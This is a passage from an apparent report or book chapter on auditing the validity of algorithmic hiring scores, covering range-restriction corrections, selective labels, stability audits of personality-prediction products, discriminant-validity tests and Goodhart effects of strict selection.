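In a concurrent study, the employer hired its staff before they took the test, using some other method such as an interview. Their test scores will be less spread out than the applicants' only to the extent that test scores correlate with interview ratings. Sackett and colleagues found that different kinds of selection procedure correlate at about 0.50 at most. Even at that level, if an employer hires the top 30% of its interviewees, their test scores will spread 0.90 times as widely as the applicants'.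 Using 0.9 instead of 0.6 in the formula raises the observed 0.185 to about 0.20 instead of 0.30.

Researchers who combined many studies in a meta-analysis rarely knew the spread of applicants' scores in each one. They took u from the few studies that reported it, which were predictive studies, and applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues give the example of a European meta-analysis of cognitive tests by Salgado and colleagues. The average observed correlation was 0.29. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction, with an average u of 1.61, raised it to 0.62. But 78% of the studies were of current employees, where a u of 1.61 is implausible, so Sackett and colleagues go back to 0.40.

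Some of the u values in that analysis were calculated from hiring rates, on the assumption that employers had selected on the test alone. Data on US college admissions show how large the resulting error can be. Across 174 colleges, the average offer rate was 62%. If colleges had selected on SAT scores alone, that rate would imply a u of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

### Old and new estimates

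A 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter was the standard reference for many years. The table compares some of its estimates with the revised ones. In a structured interview, interviewers ask set questions and rate the answers by set standards. Empirically keyed biodata are biographical questionnaires whose scoring weights come from data on how earlier respondents performed. True correlations differ between settings, so the last column gives the value that about 90% of true correlations should exceed.

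| Procedure | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Structured interviews now rank first, and cognitive tests no longer rank near the top. Range restriction accounts for only part of the change. The old figure for cognitive tests came from the earlier GATB studies and covered only jobs of medium complexity. The new figure covers all jobs and adds European studies and the later GATB studies, in which the observed correlations were lower.

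Defenders of the older values replied quickly. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the reasoning for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Critics also objected that most of the new estimates are effectively uncorrected, and that an analysis of cognitive tests should account for job complexity.

Some restriction probably occurs in most studies, so the critics are right that a correction of zero is a little too low. Sackett and colleagues accept this but defend zero as the more cautious error when nobody knows the applicants' spread. They calculated that with the largest average restriction they consider plausible, the estimate for cognitive tests rises from 0.31 to 0.34, and to 0.36 if supervisors' ratings are also less reliable than they assume. The estimate would return to 0.51 only if most employers in the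 old studies had selected their staff on something almost identical to the test. That seems unlikely, so the lower figures are the better guide.

An auditor of a learned model usually has an easier task than a meta-analyst. A vendor that scores every applicant online has all the scores, so it can and should calculate u rather than borrow a value. But heavy restriction may be more common with these models. If a vendor tests a new version of its model on people whom the old version selected, the two sets of scores may correlate at 0.90. Hiring the top 30% on the old version would then reduce the spread of the new scores to 0.63 of its value among all applicants, and the large correction would be justified.

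### Unreliable supervisor ratings

Even a score that measured job performance perfectly could not correlate perfectly with supervisors' ratings, because supervisors disagree with each other. Two supervisors' ratings of the same workers typically correlate at 0.52 or 0.60, depending on the research. To estimate how well a score would predict ratings free of this disagreement, researchers divide the observed correlation between scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between supervisors. Dividing by √0.60 raises a correlation by 29%, and dividing by √0.52 raises it by 39%.

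The correction is reasonable in principle, since noise in the measure of performance shouldn't count against the score. Most psychologists in the field accept agreement between raters as the right measure of reliability, though a minority do not. Two vendors with the same observed correlation could still report corrected correlations 7% apart because one assumed a reliability of 0.52 and the other 0.60. The correction also doesn't remove errors that supervisors share. If they all favour agents who talk fast, they will agree with each other, and the ratings will look reliable.

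Two corrections together can double a correlation. Across the studies of cognitive tests that Sackett and colleagues combined, the average observed correlation was 0.24. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 raises it to 0.31, and then applying the range correction for a ratio of 0.6 raises it to 0.48. An auditor should ask for the observed correlation first, and then for each correction separately, with the data that supports it.

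### People the employer never hired

The range correction assumes that people with the same score would perform equally well on average whether or not the employer hired them. That is often false, because recruiters respond to things the model can't detect. As explained in the previous section, applicants who weren't hired have missing outcomes, not failures. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because past decisions determined who would have one.

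Suppose 70% of high-scoring applicants would do well at the call centre, compared with 40% of low-scoring ones. In the past, recruiters hired high scorers without much thought but hired low scorers only if they were outstanding on the phone, and 70% of those did well. High and low scorers therefore perform equally well among the people hired, which makes the score look worthless even though success rates in the applicant pool differ by 30 percentage points. The centre might also conclude from its records that low scorers do fine and start hiring them without the phone test, in which case only 40% would succeed. No formula based on the spread of scores can correct these mistakes, because the missing information is what the recruiters heard on the phone.

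The most direct remedy is to hire some applicants at random. The lotteries near the cut score described earlier give outcomes only for people around the cut, so to learn about everyone else, the centre would have to draw from the whole pool. Suppose it hires the top 40 applicants by score and fills the last 10 places by lottery among the other 460. If the true correlation between score and performance is 0.30, the new recruits would perform, on average, about 0.44 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with about 0.53 if all 50 were hired by score. After ten rounds, the centre would have 100 lottery recruits and could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of applicants outside the top 40 who do well.

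An employer can reduce the cost of a hiring lottery by giving higher scorers a better chance, as long as every applicant has some chance and the employer records it. It then weights each recruit's outcome by the inverse of that chance, so a recruit who had a 2% chance counts as 50 applicants and one who had a 50% chance counts as two. But the estimate becomes unstable if it depends on a few recruits with very large weights.

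An employer that won't hire at random may be able to use differences between its recruiters instead. Suppose the centre assigns applications to two recruiters in turn, so that both see similar people. The strict one hires 20 of every 100 applicants, and 15 of them do well. The lenient one hires 30 of every 100, and 20 of them do well. The lenient recruiter hires 10 more people and gets 5 more who do well, so applicants whom only the lenient recruiter would hire succeed about half the time. If the model predicts that only a fifth of these applicants will succeed, its predictions for them are too low.

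This calculation requires that the lenient recruiter would also hire everyone the strict one hires. If one likes confident speakers and the other likes careful ones, the extra 10 are not a distinct group, so the figure of one half has no clear meaning. The calculation also requires that the recruiters not affect performance in other ways, for example by training the people they hire. The comparison provides no information about applicants whom even the lenient recruiter would reject.

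### Exploration and "Hiring as Exploration"

A third remedy is to design the model to help collect the missing outcomes. An ordinary model recommends the people with the highest predicted performance. An exploratory model also raises the scores of people whose predictions are uncertain, because hiring them would provide more information.

Suppose that 60% of 400 earlier recruits with call-centre experience did well, compared with 50% of 16 from hotels. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in those shares, are about 2.4 and 12.5 percentage points. If the centre follows what computer scientists call an upper confidence bound rule, adding one standard error to each estimate, call-centre experience scores 62.4% and hotel experience 62.5%, so the centre hires the hotel worker next. If hotel workers continue to succeed half the time, their standard error will have fallen to 5 points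 by the time the centre has hired 100 of them, and their score will be well below that of recruits with call-centre experience. If their true success rate is 65%, the centre will find out by hiring more of them, whereas a model that only picked the best prediction would have stopped after 16.

The economists Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, first circulated in 2020. They used application records for professional-services jobs at a Fortune 500 company to simulate which applicants different algorithms would have chosen for an interview. Some algorithms picked the applicants most likely to be hired. Another gave a bonus to applicants whose prospects were more uncertain and updated its estimates as it went along. Since the algorithms chose many people the company had never interviewed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have fared, partly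 by comparing lenient and strict screeners.

Both kinds of algorithm chose people who were more likely to get the job than those the company's screeners had chosen. About 10% of the people the screeners selected were Black or Hispanic. The exploring algorithm more than doubled that share, while the ordinary ones cut it to about 5% or less. The exploring algorithm improved on the screeners' choices despite the usual worry that exploration lowers quality in order to learn.

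The study measured quality by whether the company hired the person after an interview. It therefore supports exploration as a way to find people whom interviewers like, but doesn't show whether those people did the work well. It was also a simulation on past records, so the algorithm didn't affect what happened to any applicant.

### Evidence from workplaces

Some of the best evidence that learned scores predict job performance is decades old. It comes from empirically keyed biodata, which are biographical questionnaires whose weights, like a modern model's, are learned from data. Sackett and colleagues estimate that their average correlation with performance at work is 0.38, compared with 0.22 for questionnaires weighted by expert judgement. The largest meta-analysis behind the higher figure covered 49 samples with 20,564 people. The gap may partly reflect differences between the jobs and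 people in the two sets of studies, but the correlations held up well across settings.

Economists have also studied what happens when employers start to use a score. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who more often overrode its recommendations hired people who left sooner. In Bo Cowgill's field experiment, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, an algorithm screened résumés for technical jobs. Candidates it selected but human screeners would have rejected did better in interviews and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. This evidence is unusually direct, although productivity records existed only for candidates who passed the interviews and took the job.

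Recent work has added less on this point than the number of new products might suggest. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with an AI interviewer, described earlier, tested a way of interviewing, not whether a score predicts performance. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026) examined a model that rates written answers in an assessment centre, where candidates work through simulated tasks. The paper describes this use of AI as largely unexplored. The study set out to assess convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same quality) and criterion validity.

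Those two results should stay separate, because a model can agree closely with human judges and still predict performance poorly. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.80 with interviewers' ratings, which correlate at 0.42 with performance. The correlation between the model's scores and performance could lie anywhere between −0.21 and 0.88. If the model picks up nothing about performance beyond what the interviewers do, it will be 0.80 × 0.42, or about 0.34. It could be lower, because the model might have learned to copy the part of their judgement that has nothing to do with the job, such as a liking for certain accents.

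Many studies of AI recruitment report only this sort of agreement, or how well a model reproduces past clicks, invitations and hires. Zhao and Wei treat a gain on a company's private records as evidence about the task studied, not as proof of better hiring or job performance. By that standard, *Hiring as Exploration* is a study of employer agreement, while the biodata research and Cowgill's experiment include outcomes on the job.

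Independent evidence about current products is especially scarce. Gutierrez and Landers (2024), in *How to Survive the AI Revolution in HR*, a white paper for SIOP, observe that vendors publish most of the research on their own platforms. By the time an independent team publishes an evaluation, the product has often changed. The paper therefore advises employers to do their own rigorous research before adopting a tool rather than rely on vendors' claims. Gutierrez is chief science officer at SHL, which sells assessments, and Landers does consulting that includes audits of such systems, so both have a commercial interest in the field. The advice is sound, but an employer that hires 50 people a year can't follow it alone. It would have to pool data with other employers that have similar jobs and use the same version of the model.

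### What SIOP asks of AI-based assessments

SIOP (2022) lists five minimum requirements for AI-based assessments in hiring and promotion. Scores should be fair and unbiased. The content and scoring should be clearly related to the job. Scores should accurately predict later performance or another relevant outcome, and should be consistent when the same person retakes the assessment. The developer should document every step and decision so that others can verify and audit them. US law requires validation mainly where a procedure has adverse impact, but Tippins considers it a professional necessity in every case.

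The pymetrics method measures how closely an applicant resembles a group of "good" employees. Tippins warns against treating that resemblance as a prediction of job performance without further evidence. She also wants the documentation to be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the computations. Developers often report measures such as mean absolute error, which an employer can't compare with the correlation between interview ratings and job performance, so she suggests developers could also validate the scores in the traditional way.

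A new assessment can meet all five requirements without outperforming a good one the employer already has. Tippins makes that comparison one of the reasons for validation, because employers need the evidence to find alternatives that are at least about as valid and have less adverse impact. An employer that plans to add a learned score to its existing procedure should also check how much better the two together predict performance than the existing procedure alone.

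Suppose the call centre already conducts structured interviews whose ratings have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, and the vendor's score has a correlation of 0.30. If the scores and interview ratings are unrelated, the best weighted combination of the two raises the correlation from 0.42 to 0.52. If they correlate at 0.40, because people who interview well also tend to do well in the games, the combination reaches only 0.44. The vendor could truthfully report 0.30 in both cases. The centre can find out which case applies by giving the interview and the games to the same applicants and tracking the performance of the people it hires.

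## Finding out what the model responds to

An employer that tests a new score alongside its interviews learns how much the score improves its predictions, but not why. A score can predict performance through something unrelated to the work. Suppose many of the call centre's agents who regularly play video games came from the help desk of a games company that closed nearby. As a result, two-thirds of the gamers give good service, compared with one-third of the other agents. A model that detects only gaming experience will then predict good service. Its predictions will fail once gamers apply from elsewhere, and the centre could not have foreseen this from its validity study.

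The easiest way to test whether a model responds to the wrong signal requires only a customer account with the vendor. A more informative test requires people who will also take established psychological tests, and the most direct test requires records of scores and outcomes for the same people.

### Changing something that should not matter

An outsider can submit an application, change something irrelevant to the job, submit it again and compare the scores. If the same résumé scores differently as a PDF and as plain text, the model is responding to the file format or to something that varies with it. At the call centre, an auditor could have the same people play the games on both a phone and a laptop.

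*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested in this way two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Both predict personality from the text of résumés and social media profiles, and employers can rank applicants by how well the predicted personality fits a job. Both score four traits from a system called DiSC: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls calculativeness). Humantic AI also scores the Big Five, the traits that psychologists study most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The DiSC website advises against using DiSC scores to screen applicants. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI 80% to 100%, but neither explained how it measured accuracy.

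Rhea and colleagues based their tests on the vendors' assumptions. Humantic AI, for example, lets an employer rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if both sources give the same person about the same score. The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, who supplied 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they ran different versions of these through both products. The subscriptions cost about $3,000.

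For each trait, the researchers correlated the students' rank order under one version with their rank order under another. They used a psychometrics textbook's standard for tests that inform decisions about individuals, which sets 0.90 as the minimum correlation and 0.95 as the desirable level. Even at 0.95, about 10% of the people who pass on one version would fail on the other, if scores follow a normal distribution and an employer keeps the top half. That share would be about 14% at 0.90 and 50% at zero.

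### What the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal found

The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
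| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

Crystal gave two students a steadiness score of about 30 for a plain-text résumé and about 60 for the same résumé as a PDF. For two others, the PDF scored lower. Crystal gave nobody a steadiness score between 40 and 50, so a small change in how the software read a file could move a person from one cluster of scores to another. At Crystal's lowest correlation between file formats, about 19% of the people in the top half would drop out of it when the format changed. At its lowest correlation between résumés and LinkedIn profiles, about 42% would drop out, close to the 50% expected by chance.

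The researchers traced the low correlations for added links to how Humantic AI handled LinkedIn addresses. When it found one in a résumé, it appeared to import information from LinkedIn and ignore the résumé. It also saved the association between the profile and the email address. When the researchers submitted a document that was blank except for an email address they had earlier paired with a LinkedIn profile, they got that profile's personality scores back. In one case, Humantic AI linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

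These imports also inflated Humantic AI's correlations between résumés and LinkedIn profiles, because 57 of the 84 résumés in that comparison contained a LinkedIn address. Among the other 27 students, the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297. These estimates are imprecise because the sample is small, but they don't suggest that Humantic AI measured the same thing from both sources.

The comparison over 7 to 10 months is harder to interpret because students may have rewritten their profiles in the meantime, and the vendors may have updated their models. But personality should change little in that time, and neither vendor told employers how long a score stayed valid.

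Rhea and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, technical students from one university, was narrow, but they argue that it resembles a realistic pool of applicants for a job. Similar people get similar scores, and this range restriction may have lowered the correlations, though it's unlikely to explain values near zero. The audit covered only the personality scores, because the researchers did not know how employers defined their ideal candidates or set cut scores. It also did not compare any score with hiring or job performance. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, giving up possible access to the model's inner workings.

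### Repeating the test with language models

Crystal gave the same résumé the same score each time, but general-purpose language models can give different scores because they usually generate text with some randomness. Tobias Marc Härtel gave 406 LinkedIn profiles to Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, and asked it twice to rate each person's Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence. The two sets of scores correlated at up to 0.81 for traits that are easy to observe, but as low as 0.31 for less visible ones.

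Averaging several runs makes the scores more consistent. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer the same qualities from short online group discussions among 363 people. The averages of four runs had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.92. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the reliability of a single run would be about 0.43 to 0.74, similar to Copilot's range. An employer that runs the model once per applicant would therefore get much less consistent scores than the published four-run averages.

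Both studies found that models gave different outputs when the same input was repeated. In the 2022 audit, the most serious failures at Humantic AI and Crystal appeared when the input changed. An auditor of a language-model screener needs to test for both problems, using the version the employer uses, since the two studies tested older models.

### Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury's objection

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) object more broadly that technical audits check whether a tool works as intended, but not whether the intention makes sense. One of their examples is software that judges an applicant's trustworthiness from a video interview. An auditor could find that it scores the same video consistently and selects men and women at equal rates, but neither result would show whether faces reveal trustworthiness.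 Sloane and colleagues say that claims of this kind have largely failed scientific tests.

They propose that auditors fill in a matrix with seven entries for each tool: its name, the stage of hiring where it is used, its goal, its data, its function, the assumption that makes it seem useful, and the intellectual origins of that assumption. For Humantic AI, they list the assumption that personality is a good predictor of job fit, which they trace to theories of personality types. For pymetrics, they list the assumption that gameplay predicts job success, which they trace to eugenics and the belief that ability is innate and can be revealed by testing.

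The entry for assumptions is useful because an auditor can often test an assumption once it is written down. If a vendor assumes that personality is stable, its scores should be stable too. Sloane, who also worked on the audit by Rhea and colleagues, presents that audit as an example. The entry for origins provides weaker evidence. Cognitive tests share much of the history that Sloane and colleagues criticise, yet they are useful for predicting job performance even by the lower estimates of Sackett and colleagues. A score can therefore be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong, so its usefulness doesn't show that ability is innate. A wrong theory is still a risk, because an employer that treats a score as a measure of fixed ability may never consider training or retesting the people it rejects.

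### Comparing the score with established measures

A tool's theory includes the claim that its score measures a particular quality. A patience score, for example, should agree with other measures of patience (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.

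Suppose the call centre's vendor claims that its games measure patience and attention separately. The centre asks 200 agents to play the games and complete a questionnaire on each trait. The games' patience score correlates at 0.40 with the patience questionnaire, but it also correlates at 0.42 with the attention questionnaire and at 0.75 with the games' attention score. Both game scores probably reflect something general about how people play, and the vendor's labels mislead the centre about what it is selecting for.

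A similar problem appeared in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), which compared trait scores from a chat with a language model against scores from an established questionnaire. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with conscientiousness at 0.42. But when the researchers grouped the measures by similarity, the chat's conscientiousness scores were grouped with extraversion rather than with the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores. An employer that used the chat to find careful workers might end up with outgoing ones, and could not tell this from the correlation alone.

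Agreement was much weaker in the group discussions that *From Tasks to Traits* studied. The model's scores correlated with trait tests at 0.20 for openness and intelligence, at 0.12 to 0.16 for narcissism, extraversion and agreeableness, and at 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness. Even the highest correlation accounts for only 4% of the variance in the test scores. Averaging had made the model's scores fairly reliable, so most of what each score reliably measured was something other than the trait it was named for.

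The model may not be the main cause, because trained people who read transcripts of 100 of the discussions did slightly worse than the model on most traits. A short transcript may contain little evidence about personality. According to *From Tasks to Traits*, richer material would probably give correlations at least as high as those it found. The paper also lists discriminant validity among the problems that make the scores insufficient on their own for selection. Human assessors have long had a similar difficulty with simulated work tasks, where their ratings depend more on the exercise than on the skill being rated.

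Härtel's study of LinkedIn profiles found correlations of 0.24 for intelligence and 0.20 for openness and extraversion, along with poor discriminant validity and a bias towards favourable ratings. The last two faults may be connected, because a polished profile could raise every desirable score at once, making scores for different traits rise and fall together. Härtel concludes that claims about reading personality from LinkedIn are potentially harmful.

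*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, 2026) reports evidence of discriminant and criterion-related validity for models trained to score personality from written answers. Prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones because people's answers contained more information about that trait. This suggests that an employer should be more suspicious of a trait score when the applicant wrote the text for another purpose, such as a LinkedIn profile.

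Convergence tests only partly address Sloane and colleagues' criticism. They can show that a score fails to measure the quality it is supposed to measure, but they take the established measure as the standard. If a questionnaire captures how people like to describe themselves, a model can agree with it by learning the same thing. Agreement also doesn't show that the quality matters for the job. The tests are hard to apply when a developer claims that a model predicts performance but doesn't name a trait it measures, because the auditor has no established measure to compare it with.

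### Coston's falsification test

For such a model, an auditor can compare how well the score predicts different outcomes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor lists permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the quality the employer wants but can't observe directly. The auditor also names an impermissible outcome, which the score should not be predicting, such as race, gender, or something merely irrelevant. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should not be detecting chronic pain instead. All the outcomes must have two values, such as yes and no.

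The auditor calibrates the raw score to each outcome separately, because the same number can't serve as a prediction of every outcome. The auditor sets some people aside and uses their data to fit one curve that converts the score into a probability of good service, and another that converts it into a probability of, say, playing video games. For everyone else, the auditor then computes a loss, which measures how far each probability was from the actual outcome. The score has discriminant validity against the impermissible outcome only if its expected loss is lower for every permissible outcome than for the impermissible one.

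Suppose the call centre has 400 agents, half with high scores and half with low ones. Good service is the permissible outcome, and 60% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers provide it. Playing video games is the impermissible outcome, and 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers play them. Given the figures at the start of this section's example, we would expect these percentages if gaming were the only link between the score and good service. Calibration gives each high scorer a probability of 0.6 for good service and 0.8 for gaming.

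One common loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. For good service, a high scorer has a loss of 0.4², or 0.16, in 60% of cases and 0.6², or 0.36, in the other 40%. The average is 0.24, and it is the same for low scorers. For gaming, the average loss is lower, at 0.16. The score therefore fails because it predicts gaming better than good service.

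Suppose the centre also counts staying for a year as a permissible outcome, and 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers stay. The loss for staying is 0.09, which is lower than the loss for gaming. The score still fails, because it has to predict both permissible outcomes better than it predicts gaming. Without this rule, a vendor could pass by adding one outcome that its score happens to predict well.

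Even when the losses come out in the right order, the difference could be due to chance. Coston's test therefore assumes that the score lacks discriminant validity unless the data make that implausible. If there is one permissible outcome, the test compares the two losses for each person, and if there are several, it ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worst. A score that doesn't pass may be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small to tell, so Coston calls that result inconclusive.

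The ranking version is more lenient than the definition. Suppose the impermissible outcome always had the third-lowest loss of the four. Its average rank would be 3, above the 2.5 expected by chance, so the score would pass even though it predicted one permissible outcome worse than the impermissible one. An auditor can avoid this by testing the impermissible outcome against each permissible one separately and requiring the score to pass every test.

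### Law school admissions and the problem of unequal groups

Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. Race, recorded as white or non-white, was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, and the test did not establish discriminant validity. A version of the model trained to hide race also failed.

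The race result is easy to misread because 93% of the students were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white predicts race well without using the score at all. On the logarithmic loss Coston used, that guess has an average loss of about 0.25, while giving every student a 50% chance of being in the top half for grades has a loss of about 0.69. Calibrating the score to each outcome makes the probabilities accurate, but an outcome that most students share is still easier to predict than one that splits them evenly.

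One of Coston's additional checks seems to show the effect. About 8% of applicants were in the highest family income category, and the score barely distinguished them from the rest. Yet the model had a lower loss for income than for grades in 92% of cases, and it failed the test. A score with no information about income would probably have failed too.

Other figures support the race result for the original model. It ranked a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white one about 89% of the time, but ranked a student with above-median first-year grades above one without them 63% of the time. Its scores also correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with any permissible outcome (0.22 to 0.29). For the version trained to hide race, the correlation was 0.10 with race and 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes, so unequal group sizes may account for that version's failure.

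An auditor can correct for group size by measuring how much the score reduces the loss compared with giving everyone the same probability. At the call centre, where each outcome applies to half the agents, the baseline loss is 0.25. The score reduces it by 4% for good service and by 36% for gaming, so the conclusion there doesn't depend on group size.

### What the criminal-justice case shows

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The permissible outcome was rearrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass for age, so the test could not establish that the score does more than identify young defendants. But young defendants were a minority, so unequal group sizes may also have contributed to this result.

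Because there were two tests, the stricter one required a p-value of at most 0.025, and the result for race narrowly missed it at 0.0255. An appendix to the paper lists the same comparison as a pass. A slightly larger sample could have settled it either way, which is a good reason to collect more data after a failure.

A clear pass would not have made COMPAS a valid measure of reoffending. Police do not detect every crime, and they arrest people in some groups more readily than others for the same behaviour. A score could predict arrests better than race and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes. The records also left out defendants who stayed in detention and so had no opportunity to reoffend, much as hiring records leave out rejected applicants.

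Coston's test answers Sloane and colleagues more fully than a convergence test does, because it examines what a score predicts without accepting the vendor's account of why. If a model keeps failing, Coston advises its developers to reconsider what they are trying to predict, and warns against repeatedly adjusting the model just to make it pass. But someone must decide which outcomes are permissible, and that decision depends on a theory of good work. The auditor must also think in advance of the wrong signals the model might be using, and have data on them. If the call centre never asked its agents whether they play video games, it could not run the test that would reveal the problem with its model.

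## What happens when only the top scorers are chosen

An employer that hires only a model's highest scorers can be disappointed even if the model responds to the right signals. A validity coefficient measures how closely scores track performance across everyone in the study, but the employer depends on how closely they track it among the top scorers.

Suppose the call centre's scores and its agents' later performance both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r = 0.30 among applicants. In standard deviations from the applicants' mean, a person's performance is then 0.30 times the score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. The remainder averages zero at every score, so any group chosen on score alone will perform, on average, r times as far above the mean as it scores. For everyone above a cut score c,

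average performance = r × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

where φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at the cut and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of applicants above it. The centre hires the top 10%, which puts c at 1.28. The curve's height there is 0.1755, and dividing by 0.10 gives an average score of 1.755. Average performance is 0.30 × 1.755, or about 0.53. About 15 of the 50 recruits will still perform worse than the average applicant.

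In this model, stricter selection always raises the average performance of those hired, but it raises their average score more. Average performance rises from 0.24 standard deviations if the centre hires the top half to 0.80 if it hires only the top 1%, while the gap between average score and average performance widens from 0.56 to 1.87. An employer that expected performance to match the scores would therefore be more disappointed the more selective it was.

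The score is also less correlated with performance among the people hired, because their scores cover a narrower range (range restriction). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because the goal, here job performance, keeps improving as the cut rises, even though the correlation shrinks towards zero. The paper's proof assumes that the goal varies more than the error does. A score with a correlation of 0.30 doesn't meet that condition, since an error independent of performance would need about ten times the variance of performance to produce a correlation that low. However, the condition matters only because it guarantees a positive correlation between score and goal, and with normal distributions a positive correlation is enough to make the pattern benign.

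Employers differ greatly in how strictly they select. The average pass rate on pymetrics is about 58%. At that rate, an employer using a score that correlates 0.30 with job performance would select a group that performs, on average, only 0.20 standard deviations better than all applicants. But Bommasani and colleagues report that some clients preferred to see recommendations in five tiers. A client that interviewed only the top tier would depend far more on the highest scores.

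### When stricter selection makes things worse

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when software picks the highest-scoring of several answers, stricter selection can lower true quality only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are worse on average. The same is true of hiring everyone above a cut score, because the average performance of those hired is the average over the score bands above the cut.

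The heavy-tailed error described earlier is one cause of a downturn. Suppose a software fault gives 1% of applicants, regardless of ability, higher scores than everyone else. The table shows the average performance of the people hired, in standard deviations above the applicants' mean.

| Share hired | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Top 10% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
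| Top 5% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Top 2% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.80 | 0.00 |

If the centre hires the top 10% of scorers, one recruit in ten gets the job because of the fault, which does the centre little harm. That share rises to half if it hires only the top 2%. A validity study would probably miss the problem. If the fault produced scores five standard deviations above the mean, the correlation between scores and job performance across all applicants would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.27.

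Gui and colleagues work out the general pattern when performance has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, stricter selection keeps raising the average performance of those chosen. With Laplace errors, whose tails thin out more slowly, the benefit levels off. With still heavier tails, the average eventually falls back to that of the whole pool, as in the table.

Choosing only the top scorers can be worse than choosing by lottery if weak performers' scores vary more than strong performers' scores. Suppose half the applicants would do well at the call centre, and their scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The other half would do badly, and their scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because some of them click at random and get lucky. Among applicants who score above 1, 55% would do well, but the share falls to 42% above 2 and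 21% above 3. All the errors are normally distributed, but at high scores the wider spread matters more than the difference in averages.

Extremal failure, in which the relation between score and performance changes at high scores, can also make performance fall as scores rise. A related cause is that the score omits a part of the job that trades off against what it measures. Suppose the quality of service is speed times care, and each agent's speed and care add up to 10. An agent with a speed of 2 delivers a quality of 16, one with a speed of 5 delivers 25, and one with a speed of 8 delivers 16 again. Selecting for speed improves service up to a speed of 5 and worsens it beyond that.

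### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

Formal papers on these cases define "weak" and "strong" differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls the effect weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect weak when the goal stays below its maximum and strong only when the goal falls to its minimum. The software fault would therefore be strong under the first definition and weak under the second. An auditor can learn more by plotting performance against the strictness of selection than by applying either label.

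The earlier paper also suggests that when errors have heavy tails, the share of applicants selected should not fall below √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation. This minimum is just under half of applicants at a correlation of 0.90, and 14% at 0.99. At 0.30 the formula gives 318%, which would rule out selection altogether. But the limit comes from an analysis of small errors, and a hiring score's errors are large, so employers can't use it as a rule.

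Both papers show that the result of choosing top scorers depends on how errors relate to the goal. In one constructed example from the earlier paper, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most likely in the worst cases, so selection drives the goal down without limit. Such examples prove that selection can fail this badly, but they don't show that it often does.

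### Choosing the best of many models

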